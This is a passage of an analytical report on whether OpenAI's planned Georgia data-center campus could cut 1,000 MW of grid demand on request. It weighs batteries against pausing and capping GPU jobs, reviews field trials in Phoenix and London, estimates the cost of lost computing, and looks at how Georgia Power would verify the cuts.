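In the combined design, the batteries respond to the signal first, raising their output steadily to 1,000 MW over the first minute. The campus's metered demand falls smoothly while the chips keep working normally. The schedulers then spend a few minutes saving checkpoints and pausing jobs. Each time a group of jobs stops, the batteries reduce their output by the amount of power those jobs were using. After about five minutes, the paused jobs provide the whole cut and the batteries are free again.

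The batteries would need 83 MWh to carry the full 1,000 MW for all five minutes. If the jobs paused at a steady rate from the start, half of that would be enough.

Computing controls can already cut power within seconds, so the batteries would mainly give the operator more time to make the cut properly. The training run that needed 140 seconds to save its checkpoint could finish doing so. The operator wouldn't have to pause extra jobs while waiting for the cooling system to slow down, since covering 100 MW of cooling for 15 minutes takes at most 25 MWh. If one cluster failed to respond to the command, the batteries could supply its power while the operator found out why.

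Batteries could also make up the difference if computing measures could never cut demand enough. If only half of the campus's GPU power went to work that can be paused, those measures would cut demand by about 825 MW, on the assumptions used earlier. Covering the other 175 MW for four hours would take 700 MWh of batteries and cost about $140 million, and OpenAI wouldn't have to interfere with its users' requests.

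With a day's notice, the campus wouldn't need batteries for the first few minutes.

### Is it better than computing alone?

Reducing computing alone is the cheapest option to build, because the chips and software are already there. A four-hour battery used only for these cuts would be expensive. Its $800 million cost, spread over 15 years without interest, is $53 million a year. If Georgia Power called for fifty hours of cuts a year, the battery would save 50,000 MWh of computing at about $1,070 per MWh. It could earn back some of the money by smoothing daily swings in the campus's power demand, as long as it was full when the utility called for a cut.

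Batteries also have to be recharged, and they lose some energy in each cycle, so replacing 4,000 MWh takes about 4,700 MWh at 85% efficiency. Recharging over eight hours would add nearly 590 MW to the campus's demand. If 3,200 MW is also the most the campus may draw, it would have to slow its chips overnight to recharge, and would lose more computing than it had saved in the afternoon. Under the same limit, a campus that normally ran at 2,800 MW could recharge in about twelve hours without slowing its chips.

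CSIS points out that grid planners often assume batteries will charge during the peak, so they add them to a site's worst-case demand instead of treating them as an offset. A contract that forbade charging during the peak would remove most of the reason for this.

Several days of grid strain in a row are harder to handle with batteries than by pausing jobs, because batteries must recharge between cuts. In a summer heat wave, the campus could recharge them each night after people turned down their air conditioning. In a long freeze, heating keeps demand high through the night, and the utility might need relief in the evening and again before breakfast. A four-hour battery that emptied at 9 p.m. would have little chance to refill by 6 a.m. The five-minute battery needs only about 98 MWh to recharge, which takes an hour at 98 MW. Paused jobs do fall further behind each day, however, and some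 eventually reach their deadlines.

Pausing computing causes no emissions at the site, though the campus may use the same electricity later to catch up. Batteries cause none there either, but a full four-hour cycle wastes about 700 MWh, which a power station has to generate. That loss is a small drawback compared with running hundreds of diesel engines beside a neighborhood in a heat wave.

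## What have tests on working clusters shown?

In December 2025, a cluster in London cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds of a surprise signal and, in another test, by 40% in about a minute. The Georgia campus would have to make roughly the same cut in proportion to its size. But the London cluster drew only 130 kilowatts (kW), so its largest cut was about 52 kW, while OpenAI has offered a cut about 19,000 times as large.

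Most of the detailed results come from companies that sell the software or the chips. Google has worked with utilities for longer, but it hasn't published how many megawatts its data centers cut or how fast.

### Phoenix, May 2025

Emerald AI ran its first field trial at an Oracle data center in Phoenix. Its software controlled 256 NVIDIA A100 GPUs in 32 servers. At their usual limit of 400 watts each, the chips could together draw about 102 kW.

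Two local utilities, Arizona Public Service and Salt River Project, helped set the task. The cluster had to lower its power to 25% below its average level over 15 minutes, hold the cut for three hours, and then take another 15 minutes to go back up. It also had to stay below its earlier level when the cut ended. Delayed jobs that all restart together can push demand higher than it was before the cut, an effect engineers call "snap-back."

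The software met those terms on May 1, at Arizona Public Service's peak, and again on May 3, at Salt River Project's. It paused some jobs and gave others fewer chips on May 1, and combined pausing with power caps on May 3. In a third event, Colangelo and colleagues replayed a California emergency from August 2020, when a power station failed during extreme weather. The cluster cut its power by 15%, then by a further 10% when the simulated emergency got worse.

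Emerald AI ran 33 experiments with a total of 212 jobs. It reports that every experiment met its power target and that no job slowed down more than its priority class allowed.

Those classes set how much a job could slow down. Flex 0 jobs could not slow down at all. Over three to six hours, Flex 1 jobs could lose up to 10% of their average throughput (the work they complete per hour), Flex 2 jobs up to 25% and Flex 3 jobs up to 50%. A Flex 3 job could therefore stop completely for three hours of a six-hour experiment and still count as a success. Emerald AI and its partners based the classes on what they thought customers would typically expect, so the trial doesn't show how many real customers would sign up for Flex 3.

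The researchers tested four mixes of training, inference and fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a smaller set of data). In the hardest mix, 14 of the 32 servers ran inference that the software could not slow, 14 ran Flex 3 training and four ran Flex 2 fine-tuning. If every job had lost as much work as its class allowed, the cluster would have done 25% less work in the hardest mix and 35–38% less in the other three. So even the hardest mix had room for a 25% power cut, especially since a power cap usually reduces power by a larger percentage than it reduces speed.

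The Phoenix test shows little about whether a cluster can respond within one minute, because the utilities asked for a 15-minute ramp. Emerald AI had also measured each job's power use before the events, an advantage the software wouldn't always have on a busy campus.

The 25% is also a share of the GPUs' power, the only power Emerald AI measured. If the Georgia campus's GPUs drew 1,700 MW, as assumed earlier, a 25% cut would lower demand by 425 MW, or 13% of the campus's full load.

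### Who had something to sell

Ten of the Phoenix paper's 15 authors worked for Emerald AI. Another worked for NVIDIA, whose venture capital arm has invested in Emerald AI, according to an Emerald AI press release. Oracle rents out computing and needs power for its data centers. The other authors came from Salt River Project and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that gets much of its funding from utilities. *Nature Energy*, a peer-reviewed journal, later published the results.

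Emerald AI's value depends heavily on whether utilities trust results like these. The company had raised $68 million by March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Dina (2026), in *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down*, reports that it raised another $150 million in August, at a valuation of $1.05 billion. The next month it formed an alliance with Google and NVIDIA to promote flexible data centers. Parker (2026), in the NVIDIA blog post *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*, presents flexibility as a way to get faster and larger grid connections. All three companies would profit from such connections.

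None of this makes the measurements wrong, and the utilities had good reason to set hard targets, but there is very little independent data to compare the measurements with. *Data Center Flexibility Dataset*, a project description from the US government's Argonne National Laboratory, says that grid operators have no public data on how far or how quickly an AI data center can reduce its load, or on how much its users would notice. Argonne plans to collect such data by running language models on its own GPUs.

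### London, December 2025

The London trial came much closer to what a one-minute contract would require. Emerald AI's software managed 96 NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs at a new data center owned by Nebius, a cloud company. Over five days, EPRI and National Grid, which runs the high-voltage network in England and Wales, sent the cluster 22 events. These contained more than 200 separate power targets, and the cluster met all of them. (Engadget's *AI data centers could reduce power draw on demand, study says* mistakes the targets for events and reports more than 200 of those.)

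National Grid and EPRI chose the size, timing and ramp of each event and submitted it through a web page. Some events came with a few minutes' notice and others with none. The cluster was running fine-tuning, other training and batch inference, and its scheduler picked jobs at random as chips became free. Unlike in Phoenix, the software had no advance information about which jobs were coming.

One surprise test simulated the British power failure of August 9, 2019, when two large plants dropped 1,380 MW of generation within seconds after a lightning strike and automatic switches cut off about 1.1 million customers. Williams and colleagues, whose technical paper describes the method most fully, report that the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds of receiving the signal. A grid-scale battery can reach full output in about a second, so *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), a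 white paper on the same trial by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, overstates the cluster's speed when it calls it comparable to industrial battery storage.

The accounts differ slightly on how long the cuts took. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* gives roughly 30 seconds for the 30% cut. Williams and colleagues give "approximately a minute" for the 40% cut, while the white paper lists two immediate cuts that took about 30 and 70 seconds. The 70-second cut was probably the 40% one, in which case the cluster would have missed a strict one-minute deadline by about 10 seconds.

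A ten-second difference is hard to settle with the trial's instruments because Nebius's rack meters gave a reading every 20 seconds at best. A 40-second cut would have produced two or three readings.

The cluster could also sustain a power cut for hours. National Grid and EPRI asked for reductions of 10–40% lasting two to ten hours, and once sent four requests within ten hours. In another test, the cluster lowered its power in step with a recorded surge in British demand. The surge came from an evening in 2021 when millions of people watching England play Germany at football switched on their kettles.

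The highest-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their normal throughput during a ten-hour event, but the power cut in that event appears to have been only 10%, so the figure is a poor guide to the effect of a 40% cut. Williams and colleagues report that critical jobs still met their performance guarantees during the deeper, faster cuts. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* describes the high-priority work as simulated, so no business depended on it.

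### Has anyone tested a megawatt?

Emerald AI had completed five demonstrations by March 2026, including the one described earlier that moved some requests from Virginia to Chicago. The latest, which Emerald AI calls its largest and most advanced joint demonstration with NVIDIA, took place in Hillsboro, Oregon, with the utility Portland General Electric. The cluster cut its power by 20% in a simulated freeze. In a replay of the Northwest's record heat wave of June 2021, it cut its power by more than 25% for at least six hours on each of three consecutive days. It also held a cut for 24 hours.

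The three-day test is useful evidence for Georgia, where heat waves also last for days. But Emerald AI's announcement doesn't give the cluster's size, its response time, or a figure for how far the lower-priority jobs fell behind.

A bigger trial is under way in Santa Clara, California. NVIDIA describes it as a commercial pilot of several megawatts, with Emerald AI and the city's utility, Silicon Valley Power. Its results don't seem to be public yet.

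The largest planned test site is Aurora, a 96 MW data center in Manassas, Virginia. NVIDIA, Emerald AI and the data center company Digital Realty were due to open it in late 2026, according to the World Economic Forum (2026). Aurora would be about 740 times the size of the London cluster, and the Georgia campus would be 33 times the size of Aurora. Cutting power by 25% across all of Aurora would free 24 MW.

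For now, most evidence at the megawatt scale comes from calculations. *Creating Power Flexibility in Datacenters via Query Routing* (2026) estimates how much power a site could save by sending users' questions to a smaller model. The saving would be 0.6 MW if half of the questions suited either model, and 1.19 MW, or 16% of the facility's average power, if all of them did. The switch would take seconds. The approach is promising because the Phoenix test did not adjust real-time inference. However, users would get answers from a less capable model, and OpenAI would have to decide for which questions that was acceptable.

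### What Google has done

Google has reduced its power use when utilities were short of power, which is a harder test than a replay. Google's *How we’re making data centers more flexible to benefit power grids* reports that the company cut the power used by machine-learning work during three grid events in 2024 with the Omaha Public Power District in Nebraska. Google's *Keeping the Lights On* reports that in January of that year, a winter storm hit Omaha as its four thermal power plants went offline, and the utility asked its biggest customers, including a Google data center, to use less power. This may have been one of the three events.

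Google's earlier program postponed ordinary computing, such as processing YouTube videos, and helped grid operators in Belgium and Taiwan. Latitude Media reports that the utility sends an alert, and Google's software then calculates how much computing capacity the data center may use each hour. Hourly instructions suit a peak in demand that the utility has forecast, but they would be too slow to help after a sudden power station failure.

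A 2024 US Department of Energy report found no American data center other than Google's that adjusted its operations to grid conditions, according to Canary Media's *Google’s new plan to keep its data centers from stressing the grid*.

The 1,000 MW of demand response that Google announced in March 2026 is the total it has agreed to provide across several sites under contracts with five utilities: Indiana Michigan Power, the Tennessee Valley Authority, Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy. It is not a test result, and some of it is for data centers that have yet to connect. Google did make cuts in Omaha, but it has not said how many megawatts it cut, how quickly or for how long. It has also warned that services such as Search and Maps, and cloud customers in health care, limit how flexible a data center can be.

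### Can a site shed 200 MW in under a second?

Press coverage has attributed to the journal *Joule* the claim that a 1,000 MW data center could shed 200 MW in under a second. No *Joule* paper with that figure could be found. Engadget's article, which has "study says" in its headline, is about the London trial and mentions neither the journal nor the 200 MW figure.

The 200 MW figure is very unlikely to be a measurement. The largest completed test with a published size used 130 kW, so the figure would have had to come from modeling or from scaling up a smaller result.

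The claim could hold for the chips themselves, which can reach a new power cap in about a tenth of a second. If GPUs used 53% of the site's power, as in the Georgia example, they would have to cut their own draw by 38% to lower the site's total by about 20%, and deep power caps can do that. But the signal also has to reach the chips, and in London a 30% cut took 40 seconds even though the whole cluster fitted into three racks. A site that achieved the claimed speed would drop load about 12 times as fast as the Georgia campus would in a steady one-minute cut. That could help just after a power station failed, but it would be a nuisance at an ordinary summer peak.

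### The results side by side

| Test | Size | Depth of cut | Response time | Duration | Workload | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Omaha, 2024 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Machine learning | Google |
| Phoenix, May 2025 | 256 GPUs, about 100 kW | 25% of GPU power | 15 minutes, as requested | 3 hours | Training, fine-tuning, inference | Emerald AI, at the chips |
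| London, December 2025 | 96 GPUs, 130 kW | 30% and 40% in the fast tests | 40 seconds for 30%, about a minute for 40% | 2–10 hours in separate tests of 10–40% | Training, fine-tuning, batch inference | Emerald AI, with Nebius's rack meters |
| Virginia to Chicago | 80 GPUs, 60 kW at each site | Virginia chips capped at 54% of rated power | 15 minutes | 3 hours | Simulated user requests | Emerald AI, with Oracle's rack data |
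| Hillsboro, early 2026 | Not published | 20% to over 25% | Not published | Over 6 hours on three days, and 24 hours once | Test jobs meant to resemble commercial work | Not stated, reported by Emerald AI |
| Santa Clara pilot | Several megawatts | No results yet | No results yet | No results yet | NVIDIA data center | No results yet |
| Claim credited to *Joule* | 1,000 MW | 20% | Under a second | Unknown | Unknown | Probably nobody |

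### How much carries over to Georgia

Percentage cuts like London's could save 1,000 MW at the campus in the earlier example, even if its cooling didn't respond in the first minute. Computing equipment uses 2,800 MW of that campus's 3,200 MW, so a 30% cut in the equipment's power would save 840 MW and a 40% cut would save 1,120 MW.

That assumes a similar mix of jobs. The London cluster mostly ran training jobs that the partners had picked for the trial, with plenty of low-priority work to slow down. In the Alibaba fleet described earlier, stopping the low-priority jobs would have cut the facility's power by only about 6%.

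Power caps can work at large sites, and Meta already uses them at one of 150 MW. Random variation also matters less in larger clusters. If jobs start and stop independently, the total power of a cluster with 100 times as many jobs varies a tenth as much in percentage terms.

That advantage disappears if one training run takes up much of the campus. In London, dozens of jobs shared 96 chips, so the average job had four at most, and the software could get closer to its target by pausing one more job. The largest job in Phoenix used 64 chips. OpenAI might run a single job on hundreds of thousands of chips, which all have to slow down or stop together. Saving that job's work would also take longer. By the earlier estimate, a checkpoint would be about 1 terabyte for one of the larger London models, which had 70 billion parameters, and 14 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters.

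*AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) also describes the sudden power swings of large training runs. These swings strain electrical equipment in ways that a 130 kW cluster can't. People who spoke to Fortune (2026) said that cranks had broken off small gas engines at data centers that generate their own power, and that turbines at xAI's Colossus site had developed cracks. *Inference as Flexibility* (2026) proposes speeding up or slowing down inference to offset the swings from training on the same site. Its 150 MW example is a model, and the idea would use some of the flexibility that the campus has promised to its utility.

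None of the published results covers a whole site's cooling. The London meters were on the racks, whereas Georgia Power's meter will also measure the power used by every pump and chiller. Emerald AI and its partners acknowledge in the white paper that a 100 MW site would be more complex, because the operator has to coordinate power, airflow and cooling across thousands of GPUs.

The Georgia campus would also equal almost 25,000 London clusters acting at once. Independent faults would mostly average out, but shared faults are more dangerous. If every building runs the same control software and an update breaks it, the whole 1,000 MW load could fail to respond, or could drop all at once when nobody has asked for a cut. A trial with one controller and one cluster provides little evidence about shared faults.

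London's perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the 200 targets belonged to only 22 events and so weren't independent tests. A system that failed in one event out of ten would still have about a 10% chance of getting through 22 without a failure. Georgia Power plans to build fewer power stations because of this cut, so it would need a far lower failure rate, which 22 events can't establish.

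The tests provide the least evidence about surprise events. Phoenix had no relevant ones, since even its simulated emergency followed a script. London had several, but they came during a five-day trial, when the staff knew to expect signals and lost nothing of value if a job stopped. On the Georgia campus, a signal might come unexpectedly two days before an important training run is due to finish, and someone at OpenAI might be tempted to override the software. Aurora could test most of this if its owners let the utility choose when to send a signal while one large run occupies most of the chips, and if they publish the readings from the main meter.

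## What does a cut cost in lost computing?

A 1,000 MW cut lasting four hours would cost OpenAI roughly $14 million in lost computing, if an hour of chip time is worth what companies pay to rent it. Other assumptions give a range from about $4 million to $33 million. OpenAI has published no figure, so these are all estimates.

With ten such events a year, the campus would lose about 0.3% of its annual computing, worth about $140 million. Connecting the whole campus a month earlier would be worth about thirty times as much.

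### Counting the loss

The cost has two parts, the work that the chips don't do during the cut and the work they lose by stopping:

*Cost = (chips affected × hours × value per chip-hour × share of output lost) + (chips stopped × hours of unsaved work and restarting × value per chip-hour)*

Pausing 1,000 chips for four hours loses $9,600 of computing if each chip-hour is worth $2.40. If the jobs also lose 15 minutes of unsaved work and take 15 minutes to restart, that adds $1,200. Capping the chips' power instead, so that they run 12% slower for the same four hours, loses only about $1,150 but saves much less power.

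In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) take the $2.40 from a rental index for the NVIDIA H100. They treat the rental price as a minimum, because a company that can't get $2.40 of value from an hour on its own chip should rent it out. They expect training the most advanced models to be worth substantially more, and routine work perhaps less. To test their results, they vary the price from $1 to $4.

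The electricity saved barely matters in this calculation. Newkirk and colleagues put industrial power in Georgia at under 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, so pausing the 1,000 chips for four hours would save at most about $300. By contrast, *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Texas bitcoin mining company that in one month earned more from demand response than from mining. An AI company would need a far higher payment before it preferred to idle its chips.

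### Why a 31% power cut takes more than 31% of the computing

The first part of a power cut reduces computing relatively little. In Meta's simulations, a cap that reduced a chip's power by 25% lowered its performance by only 12%. If the Georgia campus needed only a shallow cut, it would lose a much smaller share of its computing than of its power.

Deeper caps lose that advantage. In *Investigating Power Consumption Flexibility of AI Data Centers for Demand Response Participation*, Acun, Hankendi and colleagues (2026) measured training and inference jobs on servers with four NVIDIA P100s, an older GPU. At the lowest power setting, training took about four times as long on about a quarter of the power, so it used roughly the same energy as before. Batch inference did worse, taking six to ten times as long on about 30% of the power. Newer chips will slow down by different amounts, but they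 too reach a point where a lower cap cuts power by little more, in percentage terms, than it cuts computing speed.

Acun and colleagues also simulated data centers that cut their power by up to 20% in grid emergencies, and found that this lowered their energy costs by 6–34%. Those savings don't account for the value of the delayed work. Most jobs met their performance targets, but only because the targets allowed a job to take four to six times its minimum time, depending on its type and including the wait in the queue.

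In the Georgia case, the GPUs have to cut their power deeply because other equipment keeps running. In the example campus used earlier, the operator pauses 51% of the GPUs and caps the rest at 75% of their normal power, which makes them run 12% slower. The campus therefore loses 57% of its computing while cutting its power by 31%.

If the processors and fans in paused servers also used less power, as Ji and colleagues assume, the operator would have to pause only about 35% of the GPUs, and the campus would lose 43% of its computing. If the operator used no caps and only the GPUs drew less power, it would have to pause 74% of them, and the campus would lose the same share of its computing.

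### One event of four hours

Newkirk and colleagues allow 131 MW, including cooling, for a data center with 100,000 H100s. At that rate of 1.31 kW per chip, a 3,200 MW campus would hold about 2.44 million H100s. An hour of its computing would be worth $5.9 million at the rental price.

Losing 57% of that for four hours costs $13.4 million. The operator pauses 62% of the chips at some point, because it needs extra pauses until the cooling slows down. If those chips save their work before pausing and take 15 minutes to restart, the restart time adds $0.9 million, for a total of about $14.3 million.

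The table changes one input at a time and then all three together. In the last row, the number of paused chips changes too.

| Input | Low value | Cost of the event | High value | Cost of the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value per chip-hour | $1.00 | $6 million | $4.00 | $24 million |
| Share of computing lost | 43% | $11 million | 74% | $18 million |
| Unsaved work and restart time | 5 minutes | $13.7 million | 30 minutes | $15.2 million |
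| All three | | $4.3 million | | $33 million |

The value of a chip-hour has by far the largest effect on the cost. Restart time matters little as long as the jobs have saved their work, because even half an hour is short compared with a four-hour pause. It would matter more in short events. If a power station failed suddenly and required a ten-minute cut, a 15-minute restart would lose more computing time than the cut itself.

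The slow return to full power discussed earlier would also add to the bill.

OpenAI will probably fill the campus with newer chips, which makes a chip-hour harder to value. Varun Sivaram of Emerald AI told Latitude Media that a rack of NVIDIA GB200s draws 132 kilowatts. The rack holds 72 GPUs, so each GPU would need about 2.2 kilowatts of site power if 85% of that power reached the computers. An hour of one GPU's computing would have to be worth $3.95 for a megawatt-hour to produce as much value as it does with H100s. It seems likely to be worth at least that much, since a GB200 does more than twice as much computing as an H100, and the event would then cost more than $14 million.

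### Can the campus catch up later?

A campus that is always full can't make up the time lost to a pause. A job paused for four hours finishes four hours late, and every later job on those chips starts four hours late. By the end of the year, the campus has done less work and has a longer queue than it would have had without the pause.

The event above loses the equivalent of 2.3 hours of the whole campus's output. A campus that normally leaves 10% of its chips idle could make that up by running them for about 23 hours. But a company wouldn't keep chips idle for this purpose, because leaving 10% of them unused all year would waste far more computing than a few cuts would.

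The simulation by Ji and colleagues shows both effects. Their site was about 78% full on average. When the price of electricity tripled for an hour, the site earned about $130 less in that hour than under an ordinary scheduler, but only about $60 less over the whole period, so it recovered roughly half of the loss. In exchange, users' average time in the queue rose from 1.4 to 3.2 hours.

Ji and colleagues also found that, with a chip-hour earning $2.30, electricity had to reach about $600 per megawatt-hour before it made sense for the scheduler to delay or reorder jobs. The scheduler did much more of this above $3,000. The $14.3 million event in Georgia works out at about $3,600 for each megawatt-hour saved. The two results are consistent, but they aren't independent evidence because they use nearly the same rental price.

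### A year of cuts

If Georgia Power called ten four-hour events a year, they would total 40 hours, about the time a utility might spend near its highest peaks. The campus would forgo 40,000 megawatt-hours, or 0.14% of the roughly 28 million it would use in a year at full load.

The share of computing lost would be about twice that, 0.28%, because the campus's computing output falls by a larger percentage than its power use. The ten events would cost about $143 million, with a range of $43 million to $325 million.

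A loss of 0.28% is very small compared with other losses in large clusters. Slow workers wasted 10.4% of GPU-hours in the study described earlier. Newkirk and colleagues estimated how much reliability is worth paying for in a data center that runs on its own solar panels and batteries. Raising uptime from 90% to 99% was almost always worthwhile, but the extra computing wasn't valuable enough to justify 99.9% in any location. A site with 99% uptime loses up to 88 hours a year, while the campus would lose the equivalent of about 24 hours of full output from ten Georgia events.

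But the cost grows in proportion to the hours of interruption. Norris and colleagues cite two California programs that let utilities interrupt customers for up to 180 hours a year. Cutting 1,000 MW for 180 hours would cost OpenAI about $640 million. A 25-year contract therefore needs a firm limit on how often the utility can call for a cut.

### How many hours would the grid need?

The Duke University study by Norris and colleagues is the best-known attempt to answer this question nationwide. It estimates how much new demand existing US grids could serve if the new customers cut their use when demand peaks.

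The researchers used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas that cover about 95% of the country's peak load. For each area, they treated the highest summer and winter peaks in those years as the most the grid could serve. They added a constant new load to every hour and added up the energy that exceeded the limit. If a grid's record summer peak is 20,000 MW and other customers are using 19,600 MW, a new 1,000 MW load can draw only 400 MW in that hour and has to cut the other 600 MW.

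By this method, US grids could take on 76,000 MW of new load if the new customers gave up 0.25% of the electricity they could use in a year, or 98,000 MW if they gave up 0.5%. The customers would have to cut some of their use during an average of 85 hours a year at 0.25% and 177 hours at 0.5%, usually for about two hours at a time.

Forty hours at 1,000 MW is below the lower limit of 0.25%, which the Georgia campus would reach after 70 hours. It would reach 0.5% after 140 hours. By that measure, OpenAI's commitment looks like enough to fit the campus onto the existing grid.

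But the study assumes that new customers can cut as deeply as the grid needs, and OpenAI has offered 31% at most. New customers had to cut more than a quarter of their demand in 40% of the hours with a cut, and more than half in 12% of them. The deepest cuts come at the highest peaks, when a utility has the fewest alternatives. Georgia Power would still need other supply for those hours.

Room on the grid is also limited. The study finds space for 7,700 MW at 0.5% in Southern Company's area, which includes Georgia Power. The OpenAI campus alone would take more than 40% of that, and Georgia regulators have already approved contracts for other large customers. Evolved Energy Research's *What Data Center Flexibility Really Costs*, based on a model of California's grid, finds that each added flexible data center can raise energy costs for all the others. The first few only have to cut during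 the highest peaks, but later ones have to cut for more hours.

Norris and colleagues acknowledge that their results are a first estimate. They didn't model power lines, so a grid could have enough generation for a new campus and still have no way to deliver the power. They also left out how fast power stations can start and change their output. On the other hand, they didn't count the reserves that utilities keep above their record peaks, so some places may have more room than they estimated.

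Other critics doubt that data centers will cut their power use as easily as the study assumes. Mytton, in *If only data centers would participate in demand response*, argues that duplicate sites and moving data are expensive, and that interrupting a large training run could be too risky to be worthwhile. The objection about expense is sound, but the one about training runs is weaker than it was. Hardware failures regularly stop large runs, and companies have become good at restarting them. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training one of its Llama 3 models.

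Duke's follow-up study models which power stations the country would build over the next decade. Martin Ross, a senior research economist at the institute behind both studies, said flexible data centers "will have to play a central role in lowering costs to all customers" (Nicholas Institute, 2026). Latitude Media's *The long term grid impacts of data center flexibility* reports that new gas construction would fall by up to 15%, or about 12,000 MW, if data centers disconnected from the grid during the costliest 1–2% of hours. Disconnecting for that long is a much larger sacrifice than OpenAI's. If the Georgia campus had no power of its own and shut down for 1% of the year, it would lose more than $500 million of computing.

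### What the utility avoids building

Georgia has no public market for capacity, which is a commitment to have power available when demand peaks. PJM has one, and in its auction for the year beginning in June 2027, capacity sold for about $333 per megawatt per day. At that price, 1,000 MW would cost about $122 million a year. Costs in Georgia could differ, and PJM had capped the auction price, so the price may understate how scarce capacity was.

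The $143 million of computing lost in ten events is slightly more than the cost of paying for capacity. Each hour of cuts costs about $3.6 million in the middle estimate, so cutting is cheaper than paying for capacity as long as the utility calls for fewer than about 34 hours of cuts a year. That limit is about 114 hours in the low case and about 15 in the high case.

Energy Central's *Can data centers flex their demand* quotes the economist Severin Borenstein's "intuition" that running data centers at full power probably isn't worth the cost of supplying them when power prices spike. These estimates support that view only for rare peaks. A power station that runs for twenty hours a year costs about $6,100 per megawatt-hour at PJM's capacity price, before fuel, which is more than the computing is worth in the middle estimate. At a hundred hours a year, it costs about $1,200 per megawatt-hour,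 and OpenAI would do better to pay for the station than to lose the computing.

### What OpenAI gets in return

The largest possible gain is an earlier connection. Newkirk and colleagues value each hour that chips wait for power at the chips' rental price, as this estimate does for each hour lost in a cut. By their method, connecting the full campus one month earlier would be worth about $4.3 billion, which equals the computing lost over thirty years of summers with ten cuts each. Connecting just a 500 MW first phase a month earlier would be worth about $670 million.

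That is an upper estimate, because it assumes that the chips are already bought and can't be used elsewhere. A company that expected a delay could order them later or install them at another site. Still, the gap is wide enough that the conclusion would hold even if the true value were a tenth as large.

It is less clear whether flexibility sped up the Georgia connection. Newkirk and colleagues assume a wait of about three years in Georgia, based on how long power stations have taken to connect, and find that cheap electricity still makes the grid the best choice despite that wait. Georgia Power plans to deliver the first power in 2028, about two years after the July announcement, but neither company has credited demand response for that date. Elsewhere, utilities and developers are only beginning to negotiate faster connections in exchange for flexibility, and they still lack common operating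 guidelines, according to *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026).

OpenAI might also pay lower charges. The redactions hide whether Georgia Power pays for the cuts or gives a discount. Fox 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Power approves OpenAI contract in Effingham County* reports that OpenAI will cover all the infrastructure costs of serving the site.

Latitude Media reports that, in Duke's follow-up, data centers' average electricity price would fall by up to $3 per megawatt-hour if a fifth of their demand were flexible throughout the year. At full load, the Georgia campus could save up to roughly $84 million a year, a little over half the cost of ten events.

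The value of local consent is harder to estimate. Georgia Power expects revenue from large customers to save a typical household $180 a year from 2029, according to WSB-TV. Geman reports that OpenAI makes a similar argument nationally, saying that steady demand from AI spreads the cost of the grid over more sales. Both arguments are about how much electricity data centers buy, but residents may find them more convincing if the campus also uses less during a heat wave. If the promise to cut power prevented even a few weeks of delay from local opposition, it could make up for the computing lost in years of cuts.

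### When the cost is not small

The rental price reflects an average hour on an average chip, but OpenAI may have to cut power at much worse times. A large training run that pauses for ten events in one summer loses about 42 hours, including restarts. This delays a three-month run by about 2%, which is seven times the campus's average loss for the year. OpenAI could spread the pauses over other jobs, but only if it has enough of them.

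The rental price understates the cost of losing a million H100s at once, because OpenAI might not find any replacements. A customer can rent a hundred for an afternoon at about the market price, but nobody could rent a million for four hours at short notice.

Customers usually have no reason to accept a delay. *Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute* (2026) notes that most computing contracts charge a nearly constant price and promise a certain capacity or delivery time. A customer who waits during a heat wave therefore saves nothing. Norris and colleagues note that an operator that breaks such promises can owe penalties and lose its reputation, which could cost more than the computing.

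Demand for computing may also be high just when the grid is short of power. Sivaram told Latitude Media that people now open their phones in the morning and go to ChatGPT, much as they go to Instagram. On a freezing weekday in Georgia, they would do this while electric heating pushed electricity demand to its peak. OpenAI would then have more users to serve and fewer chips doing work that can wait.

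## How would a utility check and enforce the cut?

Georgia Power could check the cut with fast, time-stamped readings from the campus's main meters, as long as the contract defined exactly what counts as a cut. Under one common definition, the campus could comply fully and still give the grid only half of the promised 1,000 MW. If the campus failed to comply, the utility could probably impose financial penalties and perhaps disconnect part of the site, but the terms are secret.

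### Two ways to measure a cut

A utility can compare the campus's draw with a baseline, an estimate of what it would have drawn had no cut been called:

*Cut = baseline − metered draw*

Or it can set a firm service level and check only that the campus gets down to it:

*The campus passes if metered draw ≤ firm service level*

Suppose OpenAI has contracted for 3,200 MW with a firm service level of 2,200 MW. The campus is drawing 2,700 MW when Georgia Power calls for a cut, and it passes the check by dropping to 2,200 MW. On paper, OpenAI has supplied 1,000 MW, the gap between its contracted demand and its firm level, but demand on the grid has fallen by only 500 MW.

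That doesn't matter when Georgia Power is deciding how many power stations to build, because it needs to know the most the campus will draw at the peak, which is 2,200 MW however much the campus was using beforehand. But if a reactor has just failed, the utility needs demand to be 1,000 MW lower than it was a minute earlier, and the campus provides only half of that cut.

Georgia Power already uses firm levels with other customers. Its *Curtailable Load Rider Schedule* (2025) sets the terms for businesses that can cut at least 200 kilowatts. The utility pays them for the difference between their typical demand and their firm level, and updates that difference every year. Under these terms, a campus with a typical demand of 2,700 MW and a firm level of 2,200 MW would earn credit for 500 MW. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's contract works this way.

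A fixed firm level of 2,200 MW would also require no cut in the campus's early years, until the first phases bring its draw above that level. The firm level would therefore have to rise with each phase. If it stayed at the same proportion of full load, an 800 MW first phase would have a firm level of 550 MW and provide a cut of 250 MW.

Baselines can also mislead because a utility typically calculates them by averaging the customer's use at the same time of day over recent working days. That suits an office building, whose demand follows the weather and the working week, but an AI campus's demand can change by hundreds of megawatts when a training run ends. By contrast, the campus's firm level in the table is 2,200 MW in every case.

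| What happened before the call | Baseline | Draw when called | Draw afterward | Cut against baseline | Meets firm level? | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady full load | 3,200 MW | 3,200 MW | 2,200 MW | 1,000 MW | Yes | 1,000 MW |
| A training run ended that morning | 3,100 MW | 2,700 MW | 2,200 MW | 900 MW | Yes | 500 MW |
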